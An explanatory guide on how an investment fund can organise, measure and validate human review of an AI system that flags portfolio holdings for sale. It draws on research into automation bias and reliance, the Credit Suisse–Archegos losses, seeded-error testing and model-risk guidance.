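At the example fund, a careful but slightly too sceptical reviewer does worse than one who approves everything. Selling all 115 flagged holdings gains 146 position-points a quarter. Rejecting a false alarm adds 0.4 points to that total, while rejecting a correct flag takes away 11.6. A reviewer who rejects all 99 false alarms therefore adds about 40 points, but loses more than that by also rejecting four of the 16 correct flags. If the reviewer recognises only 70 of the false alarms, rejecting three correct flags is enough to make the result worse than approving everything.

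Human review is more worthwhile for shares that are expensive to trade. If selling and buying back costs 0.8% of the position, recognising all the false alarms saves 79 points, enough to offset the losses from rejecting seven correct flags. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very costly errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

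### Why people accept wrong advice

Checking takes effort, and the better a system is, the less reason its users have to check it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a simple model to show how this can lower the quality of decisions. Suppose a reviewer gains 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and that checking guarantees the right decision but takes effort that subtracts 0.2 from the gain. If a recommendation is 75% likely to be right, following it unchecked yields 0.75 on average and checking yields 0.8, so the reviewer always checks and is always right. If a better system's recommendation is 85% likely to be right, following it yields 0.85 on average, so the reviewer stops checking and 15% of decisions are wrong.

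In practice a check can miss an error, so the damage from skipping checks would be smaller. Reviewers would still have an incentive to skip them, because they do the work of checking while the firm bears most of the loss from an error.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters either no tool or one that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and told them how accurate their tool was. The recruiters practiced on 12 applications with feedback, and he scored their decisions on the remaining 32.

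Recruiters with the 75% tool spent more time on each application than those with the 85% tool. They were also more accurate on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference in how often the two groups made the right decision was not statistically significant.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from the results that recruiters were right about 72% of the time with no tool, 75% with the weaker tool and 74% with the better one. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the better tool. With that tool, they therefore overturned about three more correct recommendations than wrong ones for every 32 applications. Underreliance reduced accuracy more than overreliance did, although the experiment is usually cited as evidence of overreliance.

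Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy between the two tools would replicate. It only just reached statistical significance, and the instructions gave the better tool warmer praise as well as a higher stated accuracy. He is more confident in the results for time and effort.

Older research on automation found similar problems with attention. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people using imperfect automated aids sometimes follow wrong advice and sometimes miss problems that the aid fails to report. Poor monitoring was most likely when people had other tasks to do. Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review found that clinicians who received wrong advice from software were more likely to make wrong decisions than clinicians who received no advice.

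Missed problems may be the harder error for a fund to notice. The example fund's system misses four of the 20 adverse events each quarter. An officer who read widely before the system was introduced might have caught one of them, but may stop checking unflagged companies once it is running. The fund then loses that warning, and nobody records a wrong decision because the officer received no flag to review.

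The order in which an officer sees the evidence can also affect the decision. An officer who has read only the accounts might put the chance of fraud at 5%. If the officer sees the system's estimate of 80% before reading the same accounts, they might put it at 50%. Psychologists call this pull towards a starting figure anchoring. Because of it, an officer who agrees with the system after seeing its answer has not given an independent second opinion.

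Adding reviewers may not solve the problem, because each may assume that another has checked. One reviewer working alone might catch 80% of wrong flags, while two who rely on each other might each catch only 50%, and 75% together. This diffusion of responsibility can also extend beyond the reviewers. For example, validators may assume that officers will catch whatever the tests missed, while officers assume that the validators have already ruled out such errors.

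### Explanations do not reliably help

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explaining the AI's advice nor stating its confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, though many firms expect written explanations to help reviewers tell good advice from bad.

A likely reason is that an explanation can make both right and wrong advice more convincing. The false claim about the pump maker's auditor was specific and plausible, and an officer who believed it would have been more likely to sell. Language models write more fluent explanations than many of the tools in these experiments, so they may help or mislead reviewers more.

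An explanation should help when checking it is much faster than repeating the analysis. For example, the officer reviewing the advice can look up "The auditor resigned, according to page 14 of the half-year report", but has nothing specific to look up for "Management's tone suggests growing financial pressure".

Persuasive explanations can raise the fund's profit while making its decisions less accurate. Suppose that without explanations the officer acts on 60% of correct flags and 30% of false alarms, and that explanations raise both figures by 15 percentage points. The officer makes about 12 more wrong decisions a quarter, but the fund gains 22 position-points because a missed adverse event costs much more than a false alarm. The officer is no better at telling correct flags from false alarms, and the fund could have gained as much by telling officers to act on more flags.

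### Why people reject right advice

In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether to tie their pay to their own forecasts or to a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat human forecasters. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019, with participants giving more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two results are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues found the aversion in people who had watched the algorithm fail. People may start out willing to trust a system and lose confidence once they see its errors.

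An officer at the example fund will often see errors, because six flags in seven are false alarms. After any correct flag, the chance that the next 12 are all false alarms is about one in six. With 64 correct flags a year, such a run would happen ten or eleven times. A new officer could easily conclude within the first month that the system doesn't work.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to warnings after too many have proved false or unimportant. In hospitals, for example, doctors often dismiss safety warnings from prescribing software. At the fund, dismissing a warning is usually correct. An officer who ignored every flag would be right 86% of the time but would give up all of the system's 146 position-points. Daily experience therefore misleads officers into ignoring flags, because the small successes from doing so are more frequent than the large losses.

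Some distrust can be useful. In Dell'Acqua's model, people who underestimate the system make better decisions because they keep checking its advice. But the model assumes that a check always finds the right answer. In his experiment, the recruiters' own judgment could be wrong, and those who overrode the better tool usually made the result worse.

### Evidence from lending and investment

Lending provides better evidence than most laboratory tasks because professionals make decisions with real money and repayments are recorded. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes an experiment with 428 suppliers that sold to business customers on credit. The suppliers subscribed to a service that used a neural network to score each customer and recommend a credit limit. In December 2018, the researchers gave half of them a slider to adjust the recommendation based on their own expertise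 and private information.

Over the next two months, missed payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. Almost all of the benefit came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no measurable difference for public companies or for private companies that used social media.

Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment records than those without it. Their total orders also grew much more, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. That choice would be an error by the standard of a model trained only to predict late payment, but the supplier might not consider it one.

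Suppliers in both groups could already depart from the recommendation, and did, so the experiment does not compare people with a machine working alone. Two months is also too short to see most bad debts, and Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that ran the service. The results are still a useful warning for the example fund, because all its holdings are listed companies with public accounts, which resemble the customers for which human adjustments did not help. The case for the officer's judgement is strongest for a tiny company that few people write about and whose managers the officer has met.

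A randomised experiment in car lending was less favourable to people. According to *Rise of the Machines*, loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans approved through the human process. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the human process did much worse on riskier and more complex ones, which are the kind of cases firms often plan to send to a person.

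The two experiments suggest that, even in difficult cases, we should expect a person to do better than the system only when the person has relevant information that it lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) supports this with records from a small-business lender whose loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put in a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. The study was not a randomised experiment, so the cases with more soft information may have differed in other ways.

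Loan officers may also have useful knowledge that they don't apply by default. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

In the best-known comparison for investment analysts, Cao and colleagues built an AI analyst to predict share returns from company disclosures and other data. It beat most human analysts, but people did better where knowledge of an institution mattered, as with companies in financial distress. Combining the two reduced extreme errors. This is encouraging for a fund that wants warnings of distress, but the final forecasts came from a model that used the human forecasts as an input. The result therefore supports collecting analysts' opinions, but does not show that analysts improve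 an AI forecast when they make the final decision.

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to study whether human involvement in investment advice benefits the bank's customers. They compared advice from an AI alone with advice that people and AI produced together. A firm that wants to know whether its officers catch wrong risk flags needs a different experiment.

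### Whether seniority protects

None of these studies tested a senior investment officer deciding about a large portfolio, so a firm has to judge how far they apply. Students and paid online workers have little at stake and usually know little about the task. Clinicians know their work and face serious consequences, but they can often examine the patient again. Lenders are the most similar to the officer, but they make many similar decisions and learn fairly soon which borrowers pay late. An officer at the example fund sees only 80 adverse events a year. If the officer rejects a flag on a company and the fund then sells it for other reasons, the officer may never learn whether the flag was right.

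The findings about attention should apply best to senior officers, because they are busier than most experimental subjects. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts also over-rely on automation, and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of participant had no significant effect. The exact percentages are unlikely to apply, because they depend on the task, the quality of the system and the consequences of each error.

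Experience may change the kind of errors people make without reducing their total error. Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Dell'Acqua's more experienced recruiters did better than the others with the tool that was 75% accurate, but worse with the 85% and perfect tools. They were more willing to think for themselves, which helped only when the tool made enough mistakes for them to correct. An officer with 30 years of experience may therefore be more likely to reject a story about an auditor, whether or not it is true.

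Seniority can also make an error harder to correct. A junior analyst who ignores a flag may have to explain why to a manager, but a senior officer may not have to explain it to anyone.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

In March 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when its client Archegos Capital Management, which managed the investor Bill Hwang's wealth, defaulted. Archegos used swaps, contracts that gave it the gains and losses on shares it did not own. It gave the bank collateral, called margin, for these swaps. In 2019 the bank had cut the margin on new swaps from an average of 20% of their value to 7.5%.

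Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), by a committee of its directors, concludes that the bank's systems had identified the risks but staff failed to act on them. The case shows how oversight can fail even when a warning system works, although it involved conventional risk measures rather than AI. These measures included the loss in a stress scenario and potential exposure, an estimate of what the bank could lose if the client defaulted, leaving out the most extreme outcomes.

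| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April to August 2020 | Potential exposure rises from ten to more than 25 times its $20 million limit | Staff discount the measure because the bank changed its calculation in January |
| July to September 2020 | Stress loss exceeds three times its $250 million limit | Staff switch to a milder scenario, in which the loss is still nearly twice the limit |
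| September 2020 | A new oversight committee reviews the client | It sets no deadline and does not discuss the client again for over five months |
| January and February 2021 | The bank lowers the client's credit rating | It raises the two limits to $50 million and $500 million |
| February 2021 | The rules for the client's other portfolio would require $3 billion more margin | Staff propose gentler rules that require $1.3 billion, and the client ignores them |
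| 8 March 2021 | The committee reviews the client again | It decides to ask for $250 million if there is no progress by the middle of the following week |
| 11 to 19 March 2021 | The client asks for spare collateral back | Staff approve payments of $2.4 billion |

Archegos's largest holdings began to fall on 22 March, and it defaulted four days later.

The staff's response to the first warning resembles alert fatigue, but it began with reasonable doubt about a measure whose method had just changed. They could have recalculated the measure or relied on another until they trusted it again. Instead they discounted its warnings for months, while the stress test was giving similar ones. When the stress test also became inconvenient, they chose a milder one. An investment fund does the same thing if it raises the threshold for flags because officers are tired of them, without checking which adverse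 events it will now miss.

Nobody was clearly responsible for the problem. Neither of the two heads of the business believed he was responsible for the US swaps unit, and the traders left credit risk to a separate team. The bank had appointed a former salesman who had covered Archegos to lead that team. Senior staff told the investigators they struggled to absorb the large number of reports they received. After the loss, the bank punished 23 people, removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*.

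Psychology explains only part of why staff ignored the risk estimates. They also feared losing the client, and more accurate estimates would not have changed that. When the credit risk team suggested asking for $1 billion more in margin, the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". A junior analyst had warned his supervisor in 2020 that the team managing the client lacked people willing to push back. The supervisor agreed, but when they raised the matter, the team said it was making progress.

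The investigators knew that Archegos had defaulted, which makes every warning look more obvious than it did at the time. Other clients were also on the bank's lists of limit breaches, and a client that exceeds a limit usually doesn't default. But staff could see at the time, even without the disputed measure, that Archegos was unusual. At the March committee meeting, Credit Suisse's risk staff reported that Archegos had $20 billion of positions in the swap business, compared with $5 billion for the next-largest client.

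## Organising human review and measuring whether it works

An investment fund can avoid some of the confusion at Credit Suisse by deciding who reviews what, and by when, before its AI system goes live. The fund then has to measure whether the review works, which takes more effort than writing the procedure.

### How much the system may do alone

On 25 May 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of market regulators, issued a toolkit for supervising AI. It is non-binding, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). It sets out four levels of human control, which Mondaq summarises. The last column below follows from the definitions.

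| Level | What the system may do | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | It cannot act, and the officer uses or ignores its output | No trade |
| Human-in-the-loop | It acts only if a person approves | No trade |
| Human-on-the-loop | It acts unless a person disapproves | The trade goes ahead |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | It acts without a person | The trade goes ahead |

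At the example fund, an officer "in control" writes the sell order, while an officer "in the loop" approves one the system has drafted. The second arrangement is faster, but it makes accepting a suggestion easier than questioning it.

The choice of oversight level matters most when the officer runs out of time. Suppose the officer reviews only 60 of a quarter's 115 suggested sales. With a human in the loop, the other 55 lapse. If they are as good as the average suggestion, the fund forgoes about 70 position-points, so doing nothing is not necessarily safe. With a human on the loop, all 55 sales go ahead, including any the system suggested because it confused two companies. A fund that allows this should cap the number and value of sales that can go through without approval.

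Executives at the Bank of England and IOSCO consider checks on individual outputs inadequate, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process. This makes sense for the example fund, because an officer who reviews only flags never sees the four adverse events that the system misses each quarter.

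### Finding the hours

If each of the 115 flags takes 45 minutes to review, the officer needs about 86 hours a quarter, or between six and seven hours a week. If the number of flags doubles to 230, the officer needs about 173 hours. With only 86 hours available, the officer can spend about 22 minutes on each flag, which may be enough to read the explanation but not the filings behind it.

The number of flags will also rise when they are most valuable. In a bad quarter with 100 adverse events, the same system would raise about 175 flags, and almost half would be correct. With 86 hours available, the officer could spend only 30 minutes on each. The fund should therefore arrange in advance for extra reviewers and decide which cases to review first.

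Size, reversibility and uncertainty are sensible criteria for sorting cases. Every position at the fund is worth $1 million, but flags on eight banks for the same reason amount to one $8 million decision. The fund can reverse the sale of a heavily traded share within a day at little cost, but not a public accusation of fraud. Disagreement between repeated runs is a better guide to uncertainty than the system's reported confidence. In one study covered by *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, clinicians did worse when the system indicated high certainty.

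The fund could divide the same 86 hours as follows:

| Cases a quarter | Typical case | Time each | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Easily traded shares, and repeated runs agree | 30 minutes | One officer |
| 30 | Shares that are costly to trade, or repeated runs disagree | 60 minutes | One officer, using documents an analyst has found independently |
| 15 | Possible fraud, linked flags, or an action the fund cannot undo | 85 minutes | An officer and a second reviewer |

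Sorting sends the difficult cases to people. They may do worse than the system on these cases, as in the car-lending experiment, unless they have information it lacks. The fund should also give a few randomly chosen routine cases the full 85-minute review, to check whether the sorting has missed serious ones.

### Choosing the reviewers

A reviewer needs the authority to stop or order a sale without needing approval from the person who would rather avoid that decision. The reviewer also needs enough time and a source of data separate from the system's archive, which may contain the document that caused its error. According to Mondaq, IOSCO also says the overseer should understand the system's design and limitations.

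Experienced reviewers are less easily swayed by wrong AI suggestions, but experience alone is not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with radiologists in training, also found that those with more training were less easily swayed. A fund should prefer experienced reviewers but still test them.

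### Recording the officer's view first

One way to make people think before they accept advice is to have them write down their own answer before they see it. Psychologists call this kind of interruption a cognitive forcing function. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared this method with two others, a 30-second wait and a button that people had to press to see the advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

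When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice and explanation from the start followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using one of the three devices. With a device, the share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the devices made no significant difference. The three devices also performed about equally, so the experiment does not show that writing down a view works better than a short wait.

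People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A fund that lets officers choose the screen they like best may therefore end up with the one that does the least to reduce overreliance.

A newer trial is more encouraging about judging first. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, analysed the answers of 218 trainee teachers, who chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in classroom scenarios. Those who saw misleading advice before answering copied it completely 46.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for those who answered first. With good advice, the two groups did about equally well (66.2% and 65.2% correct), although the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss from judging first. Half of the advice was misleading, which favours any method that makes people more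 sceptical.

Judging first had no such advantage among the 70 US doctors in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). One group diagnosed cases before consulting a customised GPT-4, while the other could consult it from the start. The first group averaged 82% and the second 85%, which was not a significant difference. Doctors without AI averaged 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that consulted the AI first did significantly better. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the doctors' first answers were less useful and may have lowered some doctors' scores.

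Forcing devices can also fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three such devices did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Judging first therefore seems to protect people against wrong advice, but it may also make them keep a wrong answer when the advice is right. That risk is serious for the example fund, because rejecting a correct flag costs 11.6 position-points and accepting a false alarm costs 0.4. The fund should still record officers' first views, because otherwise it cannot tell how the system changes their decisions.

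If the officer receives only flagged companies, the officer knows each one was flagged before forming a first view, so that view is not independent. To prevent this, the fund can mix in an equal number of unflagged companies. If a first view takes ten of the 45 minutes, first views of the 115 extra companies add about 19 hours of work a quarter.

The fund also has to save the AI's assessment before giving the AI the officer's view, because an instruction in the prompt to work independently is not enough. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, which were in the same prompt. In a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not received the doctor's answers.

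### Reasons, wording and second reviewers

The fund should require officers to give a reason whether they accept or override a suggestion, because accepting becomes the quicker choice if only overrides need explaining. The reason should show what the officer checked, as in "The half-year report confirms that $40 million falls due and cash is $15 million", rather than just say "I agree with the analysis". At five minutes a flag, writing the reasons takes just under ten hours a quarter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists stating reasons among the methods that have reduced overreliance, but warns that too much interruption can overload people and lower their performance.

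The wording of the suggestion can also influence the officer. In one study covered by *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, people agreed with the AI more often when it told them what to do than when it described the situation neutrally. The screen could therefore show the debt, the cash and their sources before the words "sell half". The case for hiding part of the explanation so that officers work out the rest is weaker. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that, in route-finding and proofreading tasks, partial explanations reduced overreliance less than full ones did.

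A second reviewer should decide without seeing the first reviewer's answer, and the fund needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose each reviewer rejects 80% of false alarms and 20% of correct flags, and their errors are unrelated. If either can block a sale, the two will reject 96% of false alarms but also 36% of correct flags. Across all 115 flags, adding the second veto saves about 6 position-points on false alarms and loses about 30 on correct flags. When the reviewers disagree, the fund should therefore have a named person check the documents again by a deadline, instead of automatically rejecting the flag.

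Second signatures and committees are common in finance, but the trials by Buçinca, Yan and Everett did not test them. The Archegos committee shows that a meeting can delay a decision rather than improve it. The fund should treat second signatures and committees as unproven until its own measurements show a benefit.

### Why a high acceptance rate is ambiguous

Firms can easily report how often officers accept the system's suggestions, but this rate is a poor measure of the officers' judgement. Suppose two officers each accept the system's suggestion in 190 of 200 cases. The first agreed from the start in 180 cases and switched in ten of the 20 where they had disagreed. The second agreed from the start in only 100 and switched in 90 of the other 100. Both have an acceptance rate of 95%, but the first gave up half of their differing opinions and the second gave up 90%.

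*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) separates the two behaviours. Its agreement fraction is 95% for both officers. Its switch fraction, which counts only cases where the officer initially disagreed with the AI, is 50% for the first and 90% for the second. The switch fraction does not show whether the officers were right to switch.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two ratios that do:

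relative AI reliance = cases where the person rightly switched to the AI's answer / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person rightly kept their own answer / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Low relative AI reliance indicates underreliance, and low relative self-reliance indicates overreliance. Both ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect.

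Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios with 199 people judging whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%, so people kept most of their right answers but also most of their wrong ones. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance to 39% and did not significantly change relative self-reliance. The researchers selected the reviews so that the AI was wrong half the time, so these figures are not benchmarks for a fund.

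Over a year, the example fund's system raises 460 flags, 64 correct and 396 false. Suppose the officer's first view was to hold in 40 of the correct flags and 300 of the false ones. After seeing the system's output, the officer switches to selling in 26 of those 40 correct flags, so relative AI reliance is 65% (95% interval about 50% to 78%). The officer still holds in 240 of the 300 false flags, so relative self-reliance is 80%.

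The fund should not average the two ratios, because one kind of error costs it far more than the other. If the officer had also switched in the remaining 14 correct cases, the fund would have gained about 162 position-points. Holding in the remaining 60 false cases would have saved only 24.

These ratios work for decisions with two possible answers. For probabilities, validators can use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift towards the AI's figure. An officer who raises their estimate from 5% to 50% after seeing the AI's estimate of 80% gives it a weight of 45/75, or 0.6. Like the switch fraction, this weight does not measure whether the shift was right.

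### Comparing overrides with acceptances

The override log should record the officer's first view, the final decision, the reason, the share price and the version of the system. It should record the same details when the officer accepts a recommendation, so that the fund can compare overrides with acceptances.

Suppose the officer accepts 70 of a quarter's 115 suggested sales and overrides 45. Thirteen of the accepted suggestions (19%) and three of the overridden ones (7%) are correct. The officer seems able to tell better suggestions from worse ones, although someone choosing 45 to override at random would override three or fewer correct ones about 6% of the time.

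Even so, the overrides lost money. They saved 45 × 0.4 = 18 position-points in trading costs but led to 3 × 12 = 36 in losses that following the flags would have avoided. The overrides would have saved money overall only if at most one of the 45 overridden flags had been correct.

### Seeded errors

A fund cannot rely on real mistakes alone to test its reviewers, because they are too rare and take too long to discover. Seeded errors are deliberately wrong flags or suggestions placed among real ones. Validators already know what is wrong with them, so they can tell within minutes whether a reviewer has caught them.

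The validators should copy mistakes the system has made, such as a figure in thousands that should be in millions, or an article about a different company with a similar name. They should also include omissions, such as leaving out the $15 million in cash. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends a similar exercise, in which clinicians are given intentionally wrong AI advice in simulations, but does not test it.

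Suppose officers accept 12 of 40 seeded errors. The acceptance rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%. This rules out the claim that officers catch nearly every error, but the sample is too small to tell whether they miss one in five or two in five.

Validators also need to know how often the same officers accept sound suggestions, which can be real ones that analysts have already checked. Officers who accept 12 of 40 seeded errors are telling the two kinds apart if they also accept 32 of 40 sound suggestions, but if they accept only 12 of the 40 sound ones, they are just rejecting most of what they see.

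Forty seeded errors in one quarter would take 30 hours to review and make up about one in four cases, so officers would probably become more suspicious than usual. Ten a quarter would take seven and a half hours and be harder to notice. Officers should know that the fund seeds errors, but not when. The radiologists' experiment also suggests placing some errors after a run of good advice, when people are most likely to have relaxed.

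A firm can also use seeded errors to compare two review procedures. It needs about 120 seeded errors under each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15% in the share that reviewers accept. Seeding ten errors a quarter in a single portfolio, the firm would need six years, but it could finish in three quarters if it did the same in eight portfolios.

### Keeping seeded errors out of the market

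A seeded error has to concern a real holding, because an officer would notice a company the fund does not own. That creates a risk of real trades and real rumours, so the fund needs several safeguards:

- The validators keep a register of seeded cases that neither the officers nor the developers can see.
- The order system checks every order against the register and blocks any that came from a seeded case. If it cannot reach the register, it sends nothing.
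- The screen reveals the error as soon as the officer decides, and the validators confirm that no order is waiting.
- Officers may not telephone a broker, contact the company or share the allegation before they have recorded a decision.
- The validators never seed a holding that has a real flag or is already falling sharply.
- The software removes seeded cases from client reports, performance records and any data that developers use for training.

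Before the first live test, the validators should approve several seeded sales in a copy of the order system and confirm that it blocks them all. They should also test failures such as an unavailable register or an officer typing the order by hand. The compliance team should approve the exercise, which should stop if even one seeded order gets past the block and not resume until the fund has found out why.

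### Keeping officers able to judge unaided

Officers who always start with the system's summary may get out of practice at reading accounts, and newer officers may never learn how. The fund needs that skill when the system is unavailable, and also for reviewers to notice what an explanation leaves out.

The fund can give each officer ten full cases a quarter to review without any AI output, which takes seven and a half hours in total. Recent documents from companies the fund has never held are better than old cases whose outcomes the officer remembers, since people have look-ahead bias too. An analyst lists the important problems in each case beforehand, and the officer gets feedback afterwards.

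Ten cases are too few to show a decline, but the 40 cases from a full year can show a large one. If an officer finds the main problem in 32 of 40 cases one year and 20 of 40 the next, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, provided the cases are equally hard. The officer should then do more unaided work. The recorded first views provide a second check, as long as the validators compare similar cases from year to year.

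The first views on unflagged companies, a second reviewer for the 15 most serious cases, the seeded errors and the unaided cases together raise total review time from 86 hours a quarter to about 142. At $300 an hour, the 142 hours cost about $43,000, which is small compared with the $1.5 million the fund hopes to gain from acting on the flags. But a senior officer may not have the 11 or so hours a week that this requires. The fund can share the routine cases among other qualified reviewers, who should also do unaided cases before they start approving the system's suggestions.

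## Approving the system and keeping it under control

Before officers rely on the system, someone has to decide whether its test results are good enough and write down what the approval covers. The fund then has to notice when the system changes, which can happen even if no one at the fund alters it.

### Who should validate

Although the developers know the system best, someone else should approve it, because they have already explained its odd results to themselves and usually want it to launch. In April 2026, US bank regulators issued SR 26-2, guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who have the expertise to question a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get it changed.

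Firms can easily overlook whether reviewers have enough authority to act on what they find. A junior risk analyst may discover that the system confuses companies with similar names but be unable to delay a launch that the chief executive has already announced.

SR 26-2 replaced guidance from 2011, SR 11-7, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* confirms. Under the old text, validators generally had to have no part in developing or using the model and no stake in the result. The new one puts the rigour of the review ahead of the organisation chart. That helps a fund too small for a separate validation department, but it also makes independence easier to claim. The officer can check the claim with a few questions:

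- Does any validator report to the developers, or earn a bonus that depends on the launch?
- Did the validators choose the cases and run the system themselves, or did the developers hand them the results?
- Have they ever refused to approve anything?
- Does the officer receive their report as they wrote it?

At the example fund, risk staff who do not manage the portfolio could lead the work, and an outside specialist could test the language model. The fund should choose and pay the specialist itself. If the vendor commissioned the specialist's report, the officer should treat it as the vendor's evidence.

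### When the vendor will not show the model

Few vendors will share a model's code or training data, and many do not have them because their product runs on another company's model. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) calls these "fourth-party" arrangements, in which the customer depends on a supplier it has no contract with.

Validators can run most of the tests in the earlier sections without seeing inside the model, including scoring flags, rerunning cases, altering a balance sheet and tracing claims. They need permission to run their own documents in bulk and keep the results, and the fund should get that permission before it signs the contract. For other questions, outside tests give only part of the answer.

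| Question | What the fund can test | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model memorised the outcomes? | The month in which its recall of share prices stops | The training cutoff of every model, in writing |
| Is the back-test the best of many? | Performance on a period the vendor has not seen | A log of every variant |
| Has the system changed? | Fixed cases, rerun every week | Notice of changes, and access to the old version |
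| Do other clients sell on the same flags? | How far the price falls before the fund's first order | The number of clients and their assets |
| Whose models does the product use? | Very little | A list of suppliers |

If the vendor refuses something in the last column, the fund can sometimes compensate. For example, if the vendor won't disclose the training cutoff, the fund can ignore every back-test and rely on live results. The fund has no good substitute for notice of changes, because a weekly rerun finds a change only after officers have used the new version for several days.

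The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, takes a similar approach in its October 2026 guidelines. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026), a firm should get enough assurance from the vendor to judge whether the AI suits its intended use, and add its own controls where that assurance falls short. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026), if the risk is still too high, the firm should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

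US bank regulators have proposed more tolerant guidance on outside suppliers. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) reports that banks could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or alternatives are limited. That is reasonable if the firm records which risk it accepted and who accepted it. Without that record, the firm will gradually start to treat what the vendor would not disclose as something it has checked.

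### The approval file

The approval file is a short document that lets someone who took no part in the decision see what the fund approved and on what evidence. The example fund's file might contain the following.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Flags and suggested sales for listed shares the fund already holds. The system may not send orders or contact anyone outside the firm. |
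| Version | The dated model, prompt, document sources, threshold and position file format |
| Flag results | Two clean quarters: 32 of 40 adverse events flagged (80%, 95% interval 65% to 90%), and 32 of 230 flags correct (14%, interval 10% to 19%) |
| Review results | Officers accepted 12 of 40 seeded errors (30%, interval 18% to 45%) |
| Known failures | Confuses companies with similar names, and leaves out cash when it describes debt |
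| Limits | An officer approves every sale. Orders stay below 1% of a day's trading. |
| Owner | One named investment officer |
| Withdrawal | The stopping rules, and who may use them |
| Expiry | Twelve months from approval, or the first material change |

The file should include the intervals because people will quote its figures later. If it gives recall only as 80%, a quarter in which the system catches 14 of the 20 cases it should will look like a breakdown, even though 70% is well within the interval from the tests.

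The permitted use should be narrow enough for someone to notice when staff go beyond it. Suppose a colleague starts using the flags on a portfolio of large, stable companies, where only 0.3% of holdings suffer an adverse event in a quarter. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision falls from 14% to under 5%. The system is the same, but nobody has validated it for that portfolio.

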